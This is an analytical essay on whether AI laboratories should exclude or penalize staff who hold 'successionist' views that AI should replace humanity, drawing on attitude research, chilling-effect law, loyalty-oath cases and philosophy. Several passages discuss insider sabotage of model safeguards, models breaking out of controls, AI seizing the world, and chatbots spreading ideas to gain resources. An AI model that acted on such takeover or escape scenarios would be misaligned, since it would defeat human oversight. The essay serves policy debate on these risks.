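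The example also shows why a weak correlation should not reassure anyone. Successionists in this laboratory are ten times as likely as their colleagues to commit the act, yet the correlation between the belief and the act would be only about .02, because almost nobody commits it. Wicker would have called that "only slightly related". When an act is this rare, a company learns very little from the correlation and needs to know how many times more likely believers are to commit the act.

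### Whether the harm justifies the mistakes

With these numbers, the laboratory excludes 1,000 people for each catastrophe it prevents. If a catastrophe would kill a million people, each exclusion saves 1,000 lives on average. Put that way, the mistaken exclusions seem a small harm, since nobody would keep a dangerous model within reach of 1,000 engineers to spare them having to find other work.

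A defender of exclusion might also object to the word "mistake", because applying an eligibility rule to someone is not accusing them of anything. Any such rule excludes some harmless people, as Justice White pointed out in Archie Brown's case.

However, the same arithmetic applies to everybody else, because the catastrophe is so large that any reduction in risk is valuable. Excluding a member of staff who isn't a successionist saves 100 lives on average, which also seems to justify the loss of a job. A laboratory that reasoned this way would have to exclude all 2,000 people. Some people think that AI laboratories should close, and they may be right, but their reason has nothing to do with anyone's belief about human replacement.

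The case for singling out successionists depends on their being ten times as dangerous as their colleagues, and that number is made up. If they were only twice as dangerous, excluding all 200 would prevent 0.04 expected acts, or one catastrophe for every 5,000 people excluded. If they were no more dangerous than their colleagues, excluding them would prevent no more acts than excluding 200 people at random.

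Good controls weaken the case for exclusion further, because with them in place, excluding the successionists prevents only 0.02 expected acts, or one for every 10,000 people excluded. Someone who cares only about the death toll can reply that this still saves 100 lives per exclusion. The better answer is to reduce the harm to people who are wrongly excluded. If only 100 of the 2,000 staff were able to commit the act, and 10 of those were successionists, moving those 10 to other work would prevent as many acts as dismissing all 200 successionists. A company could defend that on much weaker evidence, because the 10 would keep their salaries and colleagues, and the other 190 would lose nothing.

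Penalizing technologists for these beliefs would still require some evidence that the beliefs predict conduct, and none of these studies provides it directly. The researchers studied students, voters, religious believers and terrorists, not successionists or AI engineers of any opinion. Findings about Muslims who justify violence in a poll are a weak basis for predicting what an engineer with a theory about machine consciousness will do.

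### Slow bias

The base-rate argument counters the fear of sabotage, because sabotage is rare, but not the fear that a successionist's judgement is slightly off. A reviewer who is a little too ready to dismiss worrying test results as flukes makes that error all year, so nobody has to find the one biased reviewer in 1,000.

In another invented example, two reviewers each see 500 unusual results a year. One dismisses 10% of them and the other 14%. The second dismisses 20 more results a year, any of which might have been an important warning.

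Research on attitudes supports the worry about biased reviewing more than the worry about sabotage. General attitudes predict a single act poorly but a pattern across many acts fairly well, and a year of reviews is such a pattern. But a reviewer's instructions and colleagues exert the kind of social pressure that weakens the link between attitudes and conduct. Nobody has measured which effect is larger in an AI laboratory, or whether a successionist reviewer would lean toward dismissing results at all.

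Unlike sabotage, this kind of bias, if it exists, would be common enough to measure directly. A company could give the same 50 test results to several reviewers, without telling them which had already proved serious, and compare their answers. The comparison would reveal reviewers who misjudged results, whether through carelessness, eagerness to ship the product, or successionist hopes. It would also clear successionists whose hopes didn't affect their work, without the company having to ask anyone's views on the future of humanity.

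## Effects on philosophical inquiry and on candour

A company can test reviewers' judgement without interfering with their philosophical views. If it penalizes successionism, it may end up knowing less, because its staff, even those who think successionism is nonsense, will start to watch what they say. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people stay silent about lawful matters because they fear a penalty.

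### How a penalty silences the wrong people

Most lawyers still start from the account of chilling effects that Schauer (1978) gave in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*. He treated a chill as deterrence of lawful acts instead of unlawful ones. According to Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, Schauer thought that people who know their speech is lawful must still allow for the chance that a court will rule wrongly, and for the cost of defending themselves even if it rules correctly. A careful person therefore avoids speech near the legal limit. Justice William Brennan had made the same point in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), where he worried that critics of officials would hold back true statements because they doubted that they could prove them in court.

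Suppose an AI company says it will dismiss successionists, and an engineer there wants to post an argument about whether a conscious machine could ever have a stronger claim to life than a person. She thinks the answer is no, but she wants to present the other side fairly. The discussion might be worth $100 to her, and losing her job would cost her $300,000. If she sees more than a 1 in 3,000 chance that a manager will misread the post and dismiss her, she is better off keeping quiet. Her readers together might have gained far more than $100, but they don't pay her, so their gain does not affect her decision.

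Even Torres, a philosopher who studies the subject, has called Scott Alexander a pro-extinctionist, so an engineer cannot expect a personnel manager to be more careful with such labels.

The Supreme Court considered a similar uncertainty in *Baggett v. Bullitt* (1964), which Middle Tennessee State University cites in its account of the chilling effect. Washington State required its employees to swear loyalty oaths, and staff at its university sued. Justice Byron White wrote for the majority that the oaths were too vague. An employee who took them seriously could protect his job only by limiting himself to conduct that was "unquestionably safe". Vague oaths penalize conscientious people most, since someone who is comfortable swearing falsely has nothing to worry about.

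People who have silenced themselves find it hard to complain, because nothing has happened to them. *Chill*, a law review article, describes how inconsistently the Supreme Court treats them. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Court turned away people who said that Army surveillance of peaceful political groups had chilled their speech. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), it let a man who screened foreign films challenge the government's labelling of them as "political propaganda", because he had shown that the label would damage his reputation and his chances of re-election. Both cases were against the government, so neither would help the engineer.

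Besides fear of a court or an employer, private reactions such as harassment can deter speakers, as Youn (2013) discusses. Penney goes further and argues that Schauer's theory is too narrow. People in an uncertain situation look for the prevailing norm and conform to it, so a chill produces speech as well as silence. On this view, after a company dismissed a successionist, some employees would say nothing and others would start saying how much they love humanity, which would badly mislead a manager who took it at face value.

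Penney concedes that research on chilling effects is scarce. In an earlier study he found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects such as terrorism fell after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance. The drop suggests that chilling effects can extend to reading as well as speaking, though a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

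### Shiller's argument for replacement

An AI company's staff might stop reading some careful philosophy if their beliefs were penalized. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller, 2017) argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction to make room for artificial creatures with better lives.

He assumes that people will one day be able to build minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for love. He also assumes that their makers could leave out faults that humans inherited from evolution, such as aging, cruelty and insatiable desires.

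Shiller then turns to what we owe future generations. Most of us think it wrong to warm the planet a lot to make ourselves a little richer, even though many of the people who suffer from the heat would never have existed if we had chosen differently. Shiller calls the idea behind this judgment the Future Nonmaleficence Principle. He thinks anyone who accepts it should also accept a Future Beneficence Principle, which says that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when we can do so at a comparatively small sacrifice to ourselves, even if this changes who those future beings are.

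Shiller considers the objection that harming people is worse than failing to help them, and answers that this difference is hard to find when our choice determines who will exist. No particular person ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been, so a duty not to lower future well-being can only be a duty not to choose a worse-off population over a better-off one, which amounts to a duty to choose the better-off one. He adds that nearly every major policy has some bad effects on the far future, so if good effects could not offset them, we might not be allowed to do much.

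Shiller argues that land, energy and effort are limited, and that the same resources could support either humans or creatures who live much better. Shiller concludes that once people can build such creatures and sustain them efficiently, replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

Shiller sets limits on this conclusion. He holds that nobody may force replacement on living people who object to it, and that nobody has to die early, since each generation could have fewer biological children than the last. He allows that people may have a right to natural children that outweighs the argument, and he declines to say that replacement is a duty.

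He also answers several objections. If some imperfection makes life more meaningful, designers could include it, and humans are unlikely to have exactly the ideal amount of misery already. Medicine might perfect humans instead, but our bodies are hard to repair and expensive to feed. If the human species adds valuable diversity, a few small communities of people would preserve it.

The claim that we would lose little by being replaced looks to me like the weakest step. Shiller points out that the last humans could have their artificial descendants for company. But someone who cares whether humanity continues would count its end as a great loss, however comfortable the last generation was. Shiller regards this attachment as a bias like favoring one's own race or sex. Danaher suggests a gentler answer in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, arguing that our lives may gain meaning if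 human-like lives continue after we die, and that artificial offspring could live such lives. If he is right, part of what people dread about extinction might not happen. His argument supports creating such beings, though, and gives humans no reason to die out.

Shiller remarks that readers may treat his whole paper as a *reductio*, an argument that discredits its premises by showing that they lead to an unacceptable conclusion. A skeptic could then deny that we can create artificial minds or know that we have, hold that something about humans is irreplaceable, or hold that we owe future generations little. Each of these is a substantial claim, and it is useful for skeptics to know that they must defend at least one. They could not have learned this from Shiller if he had been afraid to publish.

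### Barnett and Panickssery on preferring humans

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has made an argument that an investigator might easily mistake for successionism. It concerns effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them want to delay advanced AI. They often reason that delay reduces the risk of extinction by giving researchers time to make AI safe, and that even a small reduction is worth a long delay because extinction would destroy an astronomically valuable future.

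Barnett objects that this reasoning applies better to an asteroid than to AI. An asteroid would leave nothing behind, whereas AIs that displaced humanity might build a civilization. Someone who wants as much well-being as possible, whoever enjoys it, can't assume that such a civilization would be worthless. She would have to argue that the AIs would not be conscious, would suffer, or would have worse values than ours, and Barnett finds that people who favor delay seldom make that case in detail. He suspects that their real reason is a wish to preserve the human species, which is not a utilitarian reason.

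He also says it would be terrible for the people alive at the time if AI killed them all. But those people might benefit from medical advances that AI brings, so he thinks delaying AI for their sake makes sense only if the risk of extinction is high.

Barnett has found a gap in the argument, though a modest premise might fill it. Suppose that an AI civilization would be worth 90% as much as a human one on average. Preventing the takeover would then save a tenth of an astronomical value, which is still astronomical and could justify a long delay. Barnett replies that, for all we know, an AI civilization could just as easily be better than ours. The dispute therefore depends on whether we have any reason to expect one to be better than the other. One might say that we do, because we know that humans are conscious, and because an AI that seized the world from unwilling people would have shown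 something about its values.

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery accepts the preference that Barnett attributes to his opponents. She agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans, but her argument doesn't depend on one. She prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family, and she would not sterilize or kill her relatives to replace them with kinder, cleverer and happier people. She objects that successionists tell people to give up this preference.

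She does not want humans to stay as they are forever. She could accept gradual change if each generation came from the last and endorsed the next, which is roughly how apes became humans. She contrasts this with a scenario in which chimpanzees breed llamas for meat, until the llamas become clever and virtuous, peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over.

Critics of Panickssery's view say that many inborn preferences, such as the urge to hurt rivals, deserve no respect. The question is whether preferring humans is more like loving one's children or favoring one's race. Panickssery can point out that few people think parents need a theory of value to justify saving their own child first. A critic can answer that parents may do this but still may not treat other people's children as worthless. Both can be right, in which case people may refuse to be replaced and still owe something to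 the machines they create.

These replies would make little sense to a reader who had never seen the argument for replacement. Mill thought that people who have heard only their own side of a question do not really understand even that side. If AI companies suppressed the argument, their engineers might still believe that humans should survive but be unable to explain why, and they would be poorly prepared for a persuasive person or chatbot who told them otherwise.

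### Singer, Giubilini and Minerva, and Hering

Philosophers have already been penalized for arguments that sound monstrous in summary. In *Practical Ethics*, the Australian philosopher Peter Singer argues that parents and doctors should sometimes be allowed to end the life of a severely disabled newborn. In June 1989 he was due to speak in Marburg at a symposium on bioengineering, ethics and mental disability. After protests, the organizers withdrew his invitation and then cancelled the event, and the University of Dortmund cancelled another of his lectures. When he spoke in Saarbrücken, some of the audience tried to drown him out by whistling.

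The protesters had serious reasons. The Nazis had murdered disabled people under the name of euthanasia, and some of the protesters were disabled themselves and did not think people in a lecture hall should debate whether people like them should live. Singer, who lost three grandparents in the Holocaust, replied that his proposal gave the choice to families and took it away from the state.

The protests also affected people other than Singer. Protesters disrupted a course in Duisburg that used his book, and the students could not finish the course. In 1991 the organizers of an international Wittgenstein symposium on applied ethics in Austria cancelled it under threat of disruption. But Singer reported that the German edition of *Practical Ethics* sold more copies in the year after the first protests than in the previous five years. The campaign seems to have spread his argument among readers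 while making it harder for German philosophers to discuss it in public.

In 2012 Alberto Giubilini and Francesca Minerva published an article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* arguing that killing a newborn could be permissible wherever abortion is, even if the child is healthy. The press reported on it within days, and Giubilini and Minerva received death threats. They explained that they had written for other philosophers and were not proposing a law. Minerva later argued that the internet had made academic writing risky in new ways, since a paper meant for a few hundred specialists can now reach millions of people who don't know its premises. She suggested letting researchers publish anonymously.

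She, Singer and the philosopher Jeff McMahan later founded the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*, which published its first issue in 2021 and allows authors to use pseudonyms. Successionists have used pseudonyms too, including Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, who wrote as "Beff Jezos" until *Forbes* identified him in 2023. A pseudonym lets an argument circulate and protects its author from threats, but it doesn't help an employer who wants to know which of its engineers wrote the argument.

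Major Harold Hering asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. He had served in the Air Force for about two decades and had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam before his missile training. The Air Force answered that a launch officer did not need to know this, and Hering said that he needed to know it as a human being. A board recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership, and he later became a long-distance truck driver.

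The Air Force could argue that a hesitant missile crew invites an enemy to strike first, and Hering's duties did depend on carrying out a valid order, so it might have been entitled to reassign him. But the gap he pointed out was real, and every trainee who heard what happened to him had a reason not to raise it again.

### What surveys find about self-censorship

In a survey published by Cory Clark and colleagues in 2024, 470 US psychology professors rated their confidence in ten taboo conclusions, many of them about sex or race. For every conclusion, some professors were completely certain it was true and others completely certain it was false. Those who were more confident in the taboo conclusions said they censored themselves more. Tenured professors reported as much self-censorship and fear of the consequences as untenured ones, although tenure exists largely to remove that fear.

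Uneven silence like this can distort what a field seems to believe. Suppose 40 of 100 professors accept a conclusion and 60 reject it, and a quarter of those who accept it say so publicly, while three quarters of those who reject it do. An observer would hear 10 professors support the conclusion and 45 oppose it, and would estimate its support at about 18% instead of 40%. Jaron Lanier's impression that few AI researchers would be content for humans to get out of the way may be distorted in the same way, since it depends on what researchers are willing to tell him.

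In 2024 the free speech group FIRE asked similar questions of 6,269 faculty members at 55 American colleges and universities. About 35% said they had toned down their writing for fear of controversy, compared with 9% in a survey of social scientists in the 1950s. The comparison is rough because the earlier survey covered fewer disciplines. FIRE also campaigns on the issue. In philosophy, Uwe Peters and colleagues (2020) surveyed 794 people and found that many, across the political spectrum, had experienced hostility over their politics. A significant minority were willing to discriminate against colleagues with opposing political views.

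These surveys share some limits. Professors who feel strongly about censorship may have been more likely to answer. Nobody checked whether the views that respondents reported holding back were worth hearing, and some self-censorship is just tact. None of the surveys asked about human replacement or covered engineers, who have no tenure and mostly work at will. If tenured professors are afraid, engineers probably have more reason to be, but that is an inference.

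### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) he explains how it can hide an opinion that many people share. Each person weighs the satisfaction of speaking honestly against the damage to his reputation, and the damage shrinks as more people speak up. So each person has a threshold, the number of others who must speak up first.

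Suppose a laboratory has ten successionists. The first will say what he thinks even if nobody else does, the second needs one other person to have spoken, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. If the first speaks, the second follows, and eventually all ten do. But if the company penalizes someone elsewhere, and the first becomes cautious enough to need one other person to speak before him, all ten stay silent. A manager could wrongly conclude that the penalty had changed all ten people's minds, when it had only made one of them slightly more cautious. Kuran used the same mechanism to explain why the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised nearly everyone, including many of the people who brought it down.

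When employees conceal their beliefs, exclusion works less well as a safety measure, as in the example of the hypothetical laboratory with 2,000 staff. Concealment also deprives managers of other information. A sensible manager would want to talk to an engineer who is becoming attached to a model and has begun to wonder whether it is right to shut it down, but in a company that dismisses successionists, the engineer has good reason not to mention it. A tester who finds signs that a model might be suffering could hesitate to report them, in case her colleagues think she has taken the machine's side.

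Even a rule that blames nobody can discourage candour. American pilots must pass medical examinations, and failing one is no disgrace but can end a career. William Hoffman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,765 American pilots and found that 56% said they had avoided medical care for fear of losing their certificate, while about a quarter admitted withholding or misrepresenting information on a health questionnaire. The sample was not random, so the true shares may be lower. The examination exists to find out about pilots' health, but fear of failing it has led some of them to hide problems. A doctor can at least measure a pilot's eyesight, whereas a company that asked about successionism would have only the engineer's answer.

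How much people hide depends on what they expect to happen if they tell the truth. An engineer who expected only closer supervision would have much less reason to hide their beliefs than one who expected dismissal.

### The case for a stigma

Defenders of penalties can answer that successionism spreads for reasons other than free inquiry. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that it may spread because it comforts people. Many who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could end in disaster, but they also want to think of themselves as good. They may grieve at the prospect of becoming obsolete, or want to be on the winning side of history. The idea that AI is humanity's rightful heir relieves all of this by letting builders see themselves as heroes and the disaster as progress.

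Kulveit says at the outset that he is explaining why the idea might spread whether or not it is true. He does think it "both false and dangerous", partly because most people want their children to inherit the future, so replacement would probably require force or trickery. He says successionists often defend the mild claim that some future succession might be good, then slide to the much stronger claim that the likely successions would be good. He also warns that AI systems themselves may spread the idea, since chatbots that persuade users of their moral worth gain attention and resources.

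Kulveit's explanation doesn't show that any particular successionist is wrong. As his critics have said, people can find comfort in a true belief, and one could explain the fear of AI in the same way, as the thrill of knowing a terrible secret. The explanation fits an engineer who came to value future machines shortly after taking a job building them, but it doesn't obviously fit Shiller, who published his argument in a bioethics journal in 2017, years before chatbots became a large business.

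Even so, Kulveit's account gives some support to stigma. If people hold a view because it makes them feel like heroes, refuting it may not change their minds, but open disapproval might make the view less comfortable to hold. Kulveit himself makes the milder recommendation that people notice when an idea is conveniently flattering and that others develop better defenses of humanity. His theory also implies that a heavy penalty could backfire, since dismissal gives successionists a chance to feel like martyrs.

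A stigma may also protect a norm that is better left unquestioned. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote in 1958 that if someone thinks it an open question whether to consider executing an innocent person, "I do not want to argue with him; he shows a corrupt mind." A society is probably safer if everyone treats mass killing as unthinkable than if everyone can recite the arguments for and against it. On this view, successionists do damage merely by making human extinction a respectable topic at conferences.

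This is a serious point, and it is part of what the protesters in Germany were saying. But the norm worth protecting is that nobody may kill people, or gamble with their lives, for the sake of a better world. Shiller and Alexander both accept the ban on force. Stigmatizing them as heavily as someone who welcomed a violent takeover would give successionists no credit for respecting the norm. Anscombe declined to argue with her opponents but did not ask anyone to dismiss them.

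The strongest reply to worries about inquiry is that a penalty need not restrict it. If a company barred successionists only from positions of control, Shiller and Danaher could publish as before, and so could engineers in other posts. In the invented laboratory, only 100 of the 2,000 staff held positions of control. On this argument, philosophy would lose very little if those 100 people had to be more guarded, or choose between a sensitive post and publicly defending human replacement. Judges and diplomats accept similar limits.

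That reply works only if people outside the posts believe the rule will stay narrow, and the engineer with the $100 post might not. It also works less well in AI than elsewhere, because people move easily between universities and companies, and some companies employ philosophers to study whether their models have interests that count morally. A graduate student who hopes for a sensitive post in ten years would have to consider how an article defending Shiller might look by then. A company could leave her free to write it only by disregarding applicants' scholarly publications, which are some of the best evidence of what they believe.

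## Where holding a view ends and acting on it begins

Even a company that ignored its applicants' publications would need a way to tell when an employee had gone from holding an opinion to acting on it. American judges and military officials have had to make this distinction for Communists, Klansmen, jurors and soldiers. They have used at least five tests, for purposes as different as prison sentences and jury selection, so the tests often give different results for the same person.

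### Teaching a doctrine or urging people to act

In 1951 federal prosecutors charged 14 leaders of the Communist Party in California with conspiring to teach that people had a duty to overthrow the government by force. A jury convicted them, and each received five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The trial judge had told the jurors not to convict anyone for opinions or predictions, and to convict only if the defendants had taught that violent overthrow was a duty, not merely a good idea.

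In *Yates v. United States* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the convictions of 14 Communist Party members, partly because the jury instructions allowed jurors to convict them for advocating a doctrine. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that, for a conviction, speakers must urge their listeners "to do something", now or in the future, rather than "merely to believe in something". In the long trial record, he found about half a dozen incidents that might count as calls to action, most of them unconnected to the defendants. The Court ordered the acquittal of five defendants because prosecutors had shown little more than their long service in the party. It let the government retry the other nine.

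By this standard, someone who teaches that humans have a duty to make way for AI is urging action only if he also tells his listeners what to do about it. Harlan admitted that the difference between teaching an idea and urging action is often "subtle and difficult to grasp", and quoted Justice Holmes's remark that "Every idea is an incitement."

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Court narrowed the kinds of advocacy that states could punish. Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had invited a television reporter to a rally on a farm near Cincinnati. The film showed twelve hooded figures, some with guns, around a burning cross. Brandenburg said that if the government went on suppressing white people, there might have to be "some revengeance taken". Ohio fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison for advocating violence as a means of political reform.

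The Court unanimously reversed the conviction, holding that a state may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if the advocacy is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. It added that teaching the moral necessity of violence differs from "preparing a group for violent action and steeling it to such action". Justice Louis Brandeis had given the usual reason for such a rule in 1927, writing that the remedy for a dangerous doctrine is more speech as long as there is time for discussion.

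*Brandenburg*'s requirement that lawless action be "imminent" fits riots better than it fits human replacement. A successionist could spend ten years persuading colleagues to give AI systems more control over a company without ever suggesting that anyone break a law or do anything that day. If AI does replace people, much of the process may look like that. Publishing a model's weights generally isn't a crime, so an engineer could urge others to do it tomorrow and still not incite lawless action. *Brandenburg* is a good rule for deciding whom the state may imprison, but it gives a company little help in deciding who should guard its models.

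### Views that impair a juror's duties

The cases on jurors who oppose the death penalty are closer to the company's problem because they concern fitness for a role. Under *Witherspoon v. Illinois*, a state could not keep people off a jury just for having scruples about executions, but it could exclude those who made it unmistakably clear that they would automatically vote against a death sentence. The U.S. Supreme Court bases this limit on the defendant's right to an impartial jury, which he would lose if prosecutors could remove everyone with doubts about the death penalty.

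Texas then used a broader test. It required potential jurors to swear that the prospect of a death sentence would not affect their deliberations on the facts, and excluded those who would not. In *Adams v. Texas* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court found that this excluded too many people, since someone might be affected only by taking the task more seriously. The Court said that jurors could be excluded for their views only if those views would "prevent or substantially impair" the performance of their duties.

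*Wainwright v. Witt* (1985) made those words the standard and lowered the proof required to meet it. A woman called for jury service at Johnny Witt's murder trial in Florida had said she thought her opposition to the death penalty would interfere with judging his guilt. A federal appeals court found her answers too unclear to justify removing her, but the Supreme Court disagreed, seven to two, and reinstated Witt's death sentence. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that trial judges need not wait for unmistakably clear answers, because jurors may not know how they will react when faced with imposing a death sentence. The justices also warned appeals courts to give trial judges wide discretion, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985).

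In *Standard for Juror Exclusion in a Capital Case* (1986), Hays called the new test poorly reasoned and inadequately justified. But the test has a clear advantage over a test of opinion, because two opponents of executions can get different results depending on whether they will follow the judge's instructions. *Adams* also contains a useful warning for AI companies. If a manager asked staff whether their views on human replacement would "affect" their work, an honest engineer who double-checks every test because she worries about extinction would have to say yes.

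The weak point is the person who decides, because a trial judge is supposed to have no stake in the verdict, whereas a manager may want the product released or may dislike the employee. Excluding people from one decision can also change others. In *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986), the Court let states remove strong opponents of the death penalty before the jury decided guilt, though it assumed that the remaining jurors might be somewhat more likely to convict. Similarly, a laboratory that removed everyone who sympathized with machines from its safety teams might be left with staff too ready to dismiss signs that a model was suffering.

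### Active members in sensitive posts

Eugene Robel had worked as a machinist at a Seattle shipyard for more than ten years and had apparently never hidden that he was a Communist. In August 1962 the Secretary of Defense designated the shipyard a "defense facility", which under a 1950 statute made it a crime for Robel to keep his job, punishable by up to five years in prison. After his arrest he went straight back to work.

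In *United States v. Robel* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down the statute by six votes to two. The government argued that Congress was regulating access to certain jobs to prevent sabotage, not punishing membership. Chief Justice Earl Warren replied that Robel would lose his job only because of his membership, and that the statute amounted to "guilt by association alone". It applied regardless of whether a member was active, knew of the party's unlawful aims, agreed with them, or held a sensitive job.

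The trial judge had tried to save the statute by adding requirements of active membership and intent. Warren refused to rewrite it, but his list of what Congress had left out works as a test. He also said that Congress could still keep people out of sensitive positions if they would use those positions to disrupt defense production, but only through narrow legislation with a "less drastic" effect on protected freedoms. He required more than membership because joining an organization does not prove that someone shares its illegal goals, which was much the same reasoning as in Archie Brown's case.

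Successionists have no party or membership list. The closest equivalent might be the guest list for Daniel Faggella's symposium, but some of those guests rejected the successionist label. A rule based on attendance would repeat the mistake in Robel's case.

Justice William Douglas attacked the focus on activity two years later, in his separate opinion in *Brandenburg*. He thought the line between active and nominal Communists marked only the difference between "deep and abiding belief" and casual belief. He had a point, since committed people are more likely than lukewarm ones to organize meetings. An employer might value activity as evidence of conviction, because attitudes people hold with certainty better predict their conduct. But an employer who uses activity only to measure conviction is still judging beliefs. Warren's requirements about unlawful aims and the sensitivity of the job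 reduce this problem, because they would exempt a deeply committed member who rejects the unlawful aims.

### Declarations of belief and promises about conduct

Harry Keyishian taught English at the state university in Buffalo. He refused to sign a certificate saying that he was not a Communist, and the university did not renew his contract. In *Keyishian v. Board of Regents* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down the New York laws behind the certificate by five votes to four. It held that a state could not bar someone from teaching for belonging to the Communist Party, even if they knew of its unlawful aims, unless they intended to further them. Justice William Brennan warned against laws that cast "a pall of orthodoxy" over the classroom.

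Five years later, in *Cole v. Richardson* (1972), the Court upheld a different kind of oath by four votes to three. Massachusetts required its public employees to swear to "uphold and defend" the federal and state constitutions, and to oppose the overthrow of the government by force or other illegal means. Lucretia Richardson, a sociologist at Boston State Hospital, refused and lost her job. Justice Harlan had written at an earlier stage of the case that the oath "does not impinge on conscience or belief", and two justices in the majority quoted him with approval.

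In *Connell v. Higginbotham* (1971), a Florida case described in the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the Supreme Court struck down the part of an oath that required teachers to affirm that they did not believe in the violent overthrow of the government. People can keep a promise about conduct whatever they believe, but they cannot decide to stop believing something. A false declaration of belief is also hard to expose, while others can often see when someone breaks a promise about conduct.

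The Massachusetts oath survived partly because the U.S. Supreme Court took it to mean very little. The Court held that the legislature had not meant the word "oppose" to impose duties of "specific, positive action", so Richardson, a hospital sociologist, would not have had to resist a coup. This made the oath safe to sign but left the state almost nothing to hold her to. An AI company that wanted its staff's promises to matter would have to be more exact. For example, it could require staff to promise not to copy a model's weights without authorization, and to shut a model down when a named officer orders it.

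### Active participation in the armed forces

The armed forces restrict their members more than any civilian government employer could. The main rule is Defense Department Instruction 1325.06, *Handling Dissident and Protest Activities Among Members of the Armed Forces* (2009). In the 2012 edition, the department forbade active participation in organizations that advocated extremist causes or illegal discrimination. It wrote that mere membership "normally is not prohibited", though a commander could look into it and counsel the member. The department wanted to preserve service members' right of expression as far as good order, discipline and national security allowed.

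The U.S. Defense Department revised its rule on extremism in December 2021, after active and former service members had taken part in the attack on the U.S. Capitol that January. Task & Purpose (2021) described the old permission to belong to extremist groups as a loophole that the revision closed. Yousef (2021), in *Defense officials announce new rules to counter extremism within the U.S. military*, reported that the new rule still allowed membership and banned only active participation. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to if participation is defined broadly enough.

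The department, now called the Department of War, last amended the instruction on 9 June 2025, and its official list, *DoW Instructions*, still included that version in September 2026. The U.S. Army's *Army Directive 2025-21 (Handling Protest, Extremist, and Criminal Gang Activities)* (2025), which cites the instruction, shows how broad the definition has become. Soldiers may not advocate or use unlawful force for political or ideological goals, and the Army lists 14 ways of taking an active part in extremist activities, including paying dues to a group to support them, displaying a bumper sticker, and "liking" a post with the intent to endorse them. The Army says it can forbid some of this even where the Constitution would protect a civilian, because a unit depends on discipline and cohesion. A commander can respond by reassigning or discharging the soldier, taking away a security clearance,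 or starting criminal proceedings.

So under the military's rule, nearly any expression of agreement with a view on the list counts as participation, while silent agreement counts as opinion. The list can change with the government. The 2021 version that Task & Purpose described covered advocacy of discrimination based on gender identity, which the Army's 2025 text does not mention. A government that added successionism to such a list would have to decide which version of the view to forbid, and a later government could widen the ban.

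### Seven people

No law treats human replacement as an unlawful aim, so some of these tests need adapting. The closest counterpart to violent overthrow is replacing people without their consent, so the table uses that for the tests from *Robel* and the armed forces. "Yes" means that, under that test, the person has gone beyond holding a view.

| Person | Incitement (*Brandenburg*) | Impairment of duties (*Witt*) | Active role in a sensitive post (*Robel*) | Promise about conduct (*Cole*) | Active participation (armed forces) |
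|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A philosopher who defends replacement | No | No | No | No | No |
| An engineer who posts that preventing it is selfish | No | Depends on his job | No | No | Perhaps |
| A safety lead who says she would not stop a worthy successor | No | Yes | Perhaps | Only if she won't promise to stop it | No |
| An employee who refuses to promise to follow safety rules | No | Perhaps | No | Yes | No |
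| A researcher who neglects a safeguard for this reason | No | Yes | Yes, if his post is sensitive | Yes | Yes |
| An executive who makes succession a company aim | No | Depends on who defines his duties | Yes, unless the plan requires consent | No | Yes, unless the plan requires consent |
| A controlling owner whom nobody can dismiss | No | Nobody can apply it | Only through legislation | Nobody inside can require one | Only if he acts on his view |

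None of the tests would justify penalizing the philosopher, at least if he rejects force, as Derek Shiller does. His job is to follow arguments, so his belief does not impair it, and he controls nothing that could hurt anyone. A philosopher who urged readers to help a violent machine would fail the military's test, though *Brandenburg* would probably still protect him.

The engineer resembles Michael Druggan. He has told a reader what he thinks of them but hasn't asked anyone to do anything, so a court could not find incitement. An army commander might be less sure, because soldiers who post something to endorse it are taking part in it. The commander would have to decide whether saying that nobody may stop a machine that threatens people amounts to endorsing force. The post doesn't say that the machine may kill them, but it would leave them without a defense. Under the *Witt* test, the answer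 depends on the engineer's job, much as Ardith McPherson's minor role protected her after her remark about the president. His view impairs nothing if he designs menus, but if he decides when to shut a model down, his manager has a good reason to ask whether he would do it.

The tests give the most conflicting results for the safety lead. Her remark incites nobody, and she hasn't joined or supported anything, but it is a statement about how she would do her job. Suppose the company expects her to stop any model that breaks out of its controls. She has announced an exception, and she would decide when it applied. That makes her very close to the juror who will not follow the judge's instructions. However, a careful manager would ask what she meant before moving her. She might mean only that a worthy successor would be no tragedy, and that she would still carry out an order to shut it down and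 argue about it afterwards. In that case a judge applying *Witt* would probably let her serve. *Robel* is harder to apply, because she holds a sensitive post but threatens not to act, while Warren was thinking of people who would use their positions to cause disruption.

The employee who refuses to promise has crossed the line only under the test from *Cole*, and he might not be a successionist. Some people refuse because the rules are vague and they take promises seriously. Others follow every rule but resent having to say so. Major Hering's case shows a better reason for refusing, since a promise to obey every order could commit a cautious engineer to releasing a model she thought was dangerous. The company can still keep the employee off critical work, because it needs to know that the people doing that work accept its rules. But it shouldn't infer his beliefs from his refusal, and it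 should change the wording to meet his objection if it can.

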